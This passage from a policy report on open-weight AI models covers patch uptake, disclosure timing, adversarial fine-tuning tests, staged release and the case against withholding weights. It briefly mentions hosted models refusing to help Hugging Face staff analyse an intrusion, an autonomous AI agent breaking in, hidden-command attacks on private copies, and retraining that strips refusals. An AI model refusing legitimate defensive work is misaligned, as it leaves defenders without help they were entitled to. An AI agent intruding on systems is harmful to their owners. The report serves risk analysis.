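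Many faults fall between these two, because criminals use models differently from other users. They have reason to avoid a hosted service that keeps logs. If 5% of the misuse went through hosted services, 15% through downloads that follow the latest version, 30% through derivatives and 50% through private copies, the same patch would reach only 15% of the misuse.

### Changing one figure at a time

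| Change | Share of all use patched | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted uptake rises from 95% to 100% | 59% | +2 |
| A large hosted service refuses, and hosted uptake falls to 55% | 41% | −16 |
| Uptake among latest-version downloads rises from 50% to 80% | 67.5% | +10.5 |
| Uptake among derivatives rises from 10% to 40% | 61.5% | +4.5 |
| Uptake among private copies rises from 0% to 30% | 60% | +3 |

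The developer should therefore secure the hosted services first, then find out why people who received the patch went back to the old version. Fixing whatever broke their products could achieve more than months of writing to the makers of derivatives. But if misuse is concentrated as in the criminals' case, the same 30-point rise covers 9 points of misuse among derivatives and only 4.5 among latest-version downloads.

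If the hosted services took a month to install the patch, the delay would reduce protection over the first 90 days as much as leaving almost 13% of all use unpatched for that whole period.

The result also depends on the size of the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. Few people own that many. If hosted services therefore carried 70% of the use and the other three shares halved, the patch would reach 76%. But nobody can count private copies. If they made up 30% of use instead of 10%, and the other groups shrank in proportion, the patch would reach only 44%.

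### Seven steps, in order

| Step | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| 1. Classify the patch | Operators install it and then remove it |
| 2. List the control points | A company missing from the list turns out to run much of the use |
| 3. Prepare versions for the main derivatives | Patched derivatives fail their makers' own tests |
| 4. Agree a cut-off date with hosting services and software makers | A large host will not commit, or exemptions have no end date |
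| 5. Publish a readiness measure | Reported uptake rises but successful attacks do not fall |
| 6. Contact the largest laggards | Messages reach the right people and nothing changes |
| 7. Report the remainder | Users and journalists take the patch to mean that the danger is over |

The developer should classify the patch first, because its classification determines what the other steps can achieve. This means asking whether the patch takes away something each group of operators wants. The patch against hidden commands protects operators, but if it also makes the model reject ordinary contracts, a law firm will treat it as a restriction. A single score for the patch would hide this problem. Commey recommends measuring how much a safeguard deters casual misusers separately from how much it hinders legitimate work.

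The list of control points should record what each party can refuse and roughly how much of the model's use depends on that party. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control left after release. Some derivatives don't name the model they came from, but Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone. These methods can find undeclared derivatives on public sites, but not files on somebody's own disk.

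Patched derivatives should be ready before the cut-off date, or their makers will have to choose between an unsafe model and no model. If three families account for two-thirds of derivative use in the example, moving all their users to patched versions would protect 10% of total use. The developer can leave the small families until later.

On the cut-off date, hosting services would stop offering the old version and loading software would refuse it by default. Warnings should start earlier, as they did in Chrome for SHA-1. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that ending downloads can still slow a model's spread, and suggests offering a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner. A faster or more capable replacement would give people a reason to switch even if they don't care about the fault. Researchers will need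 the old version to repeat earlier experiments, so the host could keep a copy for approved users.

To measure readiness, hosted services can report the share of requests that the patched version answers, and hosting sites can count downloads of each version. These figures measure different things, like ICANN's counts of resolvers and APNIC's counts of users, so the developer should publish them separately. It should list private copies as unknown, because counting them as zero would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

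The next priority is the largest operators that have not patched. In the example, unpatched hosted services account for 2% of all use. Reaching the same share of use among private copies would mean persuading a fifth of their owners, and nobody knows who those owners are.

The final report should state that 43% of use remains exposed and identify where that use is. For the nerve agent fault, it should also advise governments and chemical suppliers to assume that the old model will always be available. Tse and colleagues likewise leave the response to the wider ecosystem when a released model proves unacceptably dangerous.

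### What to announce, and when

Once a fault is announced, attackers know what to try on the copies that will never receive the patch. In ordinary software this danger shrinks as people upgrade. Commey cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on the best delay between finding a software flaw and publishing it. The delay gives the vendor time to prepare a patch. Waiting helps less with open weights, because some private copies will be just as vulnerable in five years.

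Secrecy also has limits. Once the patch is out, anyone with both versions can compare their answers to the same requests. If the developer withdraws the old version without explanation, people may rush to save a copy.

The decision should depend on who can use the warning to protect themselves. Owners of private copies are at risk from hidden commands in web pages, and only a public announcement can reach them. The developer should tell the hosted services privately, give them a few days to patch, and then publish the patch with a full explanation.

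A full explanation of the nerve agent fault would mainly help people looking for the instructions. The developer can announce that the old version poses a serious chemical weapons risk, but share the requests that expose the fault only with vetted testers and the authorities. Outsiders then can't check whether the patch works, and operators have less reason to hurry. Li and colleagues found that detailed messages about security faults worked best. Withholding the details is pointless if they are already circulating on public forums.

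### Testing the model that attackers will have

Since a patch can do so little about the nerve agent fault, the developer has to look for such faults before release. Its tests have to include retrained versions of the model, because attackers can retrain it once it is published. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks before publishing it in August 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release, so testing a modified model was realistic.

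As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines Lab describes one for its open-weight model Inkling. The company retrained Inkling to bring out its worst abilities, ran its own safety tests, and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

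Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be 63% more dangerous than the model before the first, even though every release passed its test.

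DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, also relies on comparisons. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which apply separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the safety assessment |
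| At or above that level, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the level of the leading closed models | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limits |

Rather than relying only on comparison with other models, the top tier requires a margin below limits that don't rise when a competitor publishes a stronger one. But DeepSeek sets those limits, and its own staff make up the committee, which may invite outside experts. The company must also test open-weight candidates without the filters on its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This test is weaker than hostile retraining, which can restore abilities blocked by the published model's refusals.

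The UK AI Security Institute's researchers think the two most important measures for open-weight models are audits with full access to the weights and careful selection of training data. A developer has to select the data before training, so it can't wait until the final safety test to think about it. Filtering out dangerous material has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues' method also discarded many harmless documents, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

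### Releasing in stages

A developer can also open access gradually and stop if problems appear. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai released the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though three of them work for Z.ai. The process did not settle whether the release was safe. In late September Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review).

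An early stage helps defenders only if they finish their work before attackers get a similar model. Commey calculates the chance of this for a typical defender:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, which mean average waits of about five months for defenders and just over a year for attackers. With these values, a three-month head start works 42% of the time. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after its announcement, and a head start that short would work only 7% of the time. GPT-2's largest version came out 264 days after the model was announced, and a head start of that length would work 66% of the time.

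Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for a real model. A developer should therefore tie each stage to both a date and completed work, such as tested patches for the most exposed software.

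Some models might stay permanently at an intermediate stage. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download them under rules like those for the UK Biobank's medical data, or letting people experiment in a closed environment without access to the weights. Somebody has to pay for checking applicants and maintaining the systems, and the arrangement fails if a single approved user leaks the weights.

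### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever copy an attacker uses. Özcan and colleagues recommend tighter control of laboratory equipment and precursor materials, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order can stop the buyer even if the instructions came from a private copy. These checks cover the 10% of use in the example that no patch can reach, but they slow legitimate laboratories and miss buyers who find another supplier.

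For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to repair the software that a model could help someone break into. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly repairs followed. Repairs should begin before the model's release, because an attacker can start on the day the weights appear.

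### The case against holding models back

These precautions make independent research harder. Some research on how models reach their answers requires the weights and cannot be done through a hosted service. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling outside safety research on a model close to the frontier. Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, and researchers who want to adapt a model to a neglected language may lack such credentials. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

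Withholding a model may also delay defenders more than capable attackers. Commey points out that it affects only people who can't get a similar model elsewhere. With his illustrative rates, 61% of capable attackers would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of defenders. Publishing the weights then would help a larger share of defenders than of capable attackers. It would also help casual attackers, few of whom would have found a substitute, so this comparison doesn't settle whether to publish.

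In July 2026, open weights helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in to some of its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. The incident shows that a safeguard against attackers can hinder defenders in an emergency, though Commey cautions that it doesn't show publishing weights would have prevented the intrusion.

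One developer's restraint may achieve little if its rivals keep releasing open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK estimate that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Withholding a leading model might therefore delay public access to similar hacking skills by about half a year, or not at all if an equally capable open model already exists. DeepSeek's policy could make restraint less one-sided, but the company has only just adopted it.

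Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and the share favouring controlled access moved between 7.7% and 32.3% when he widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. The comparison shows that whether openness or secrecy is safer depends on quantities nobody has measured.

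The argument for releasing a model is stronger when the risk is hacking than when it is nerve agents, because defenders can use the same hacking skills to find and repair flaws, given time and tools. Few people need to know how to make a nerve agent to protect others from one, and one person misusing that knowledge could do enormous damage. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe to publish, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
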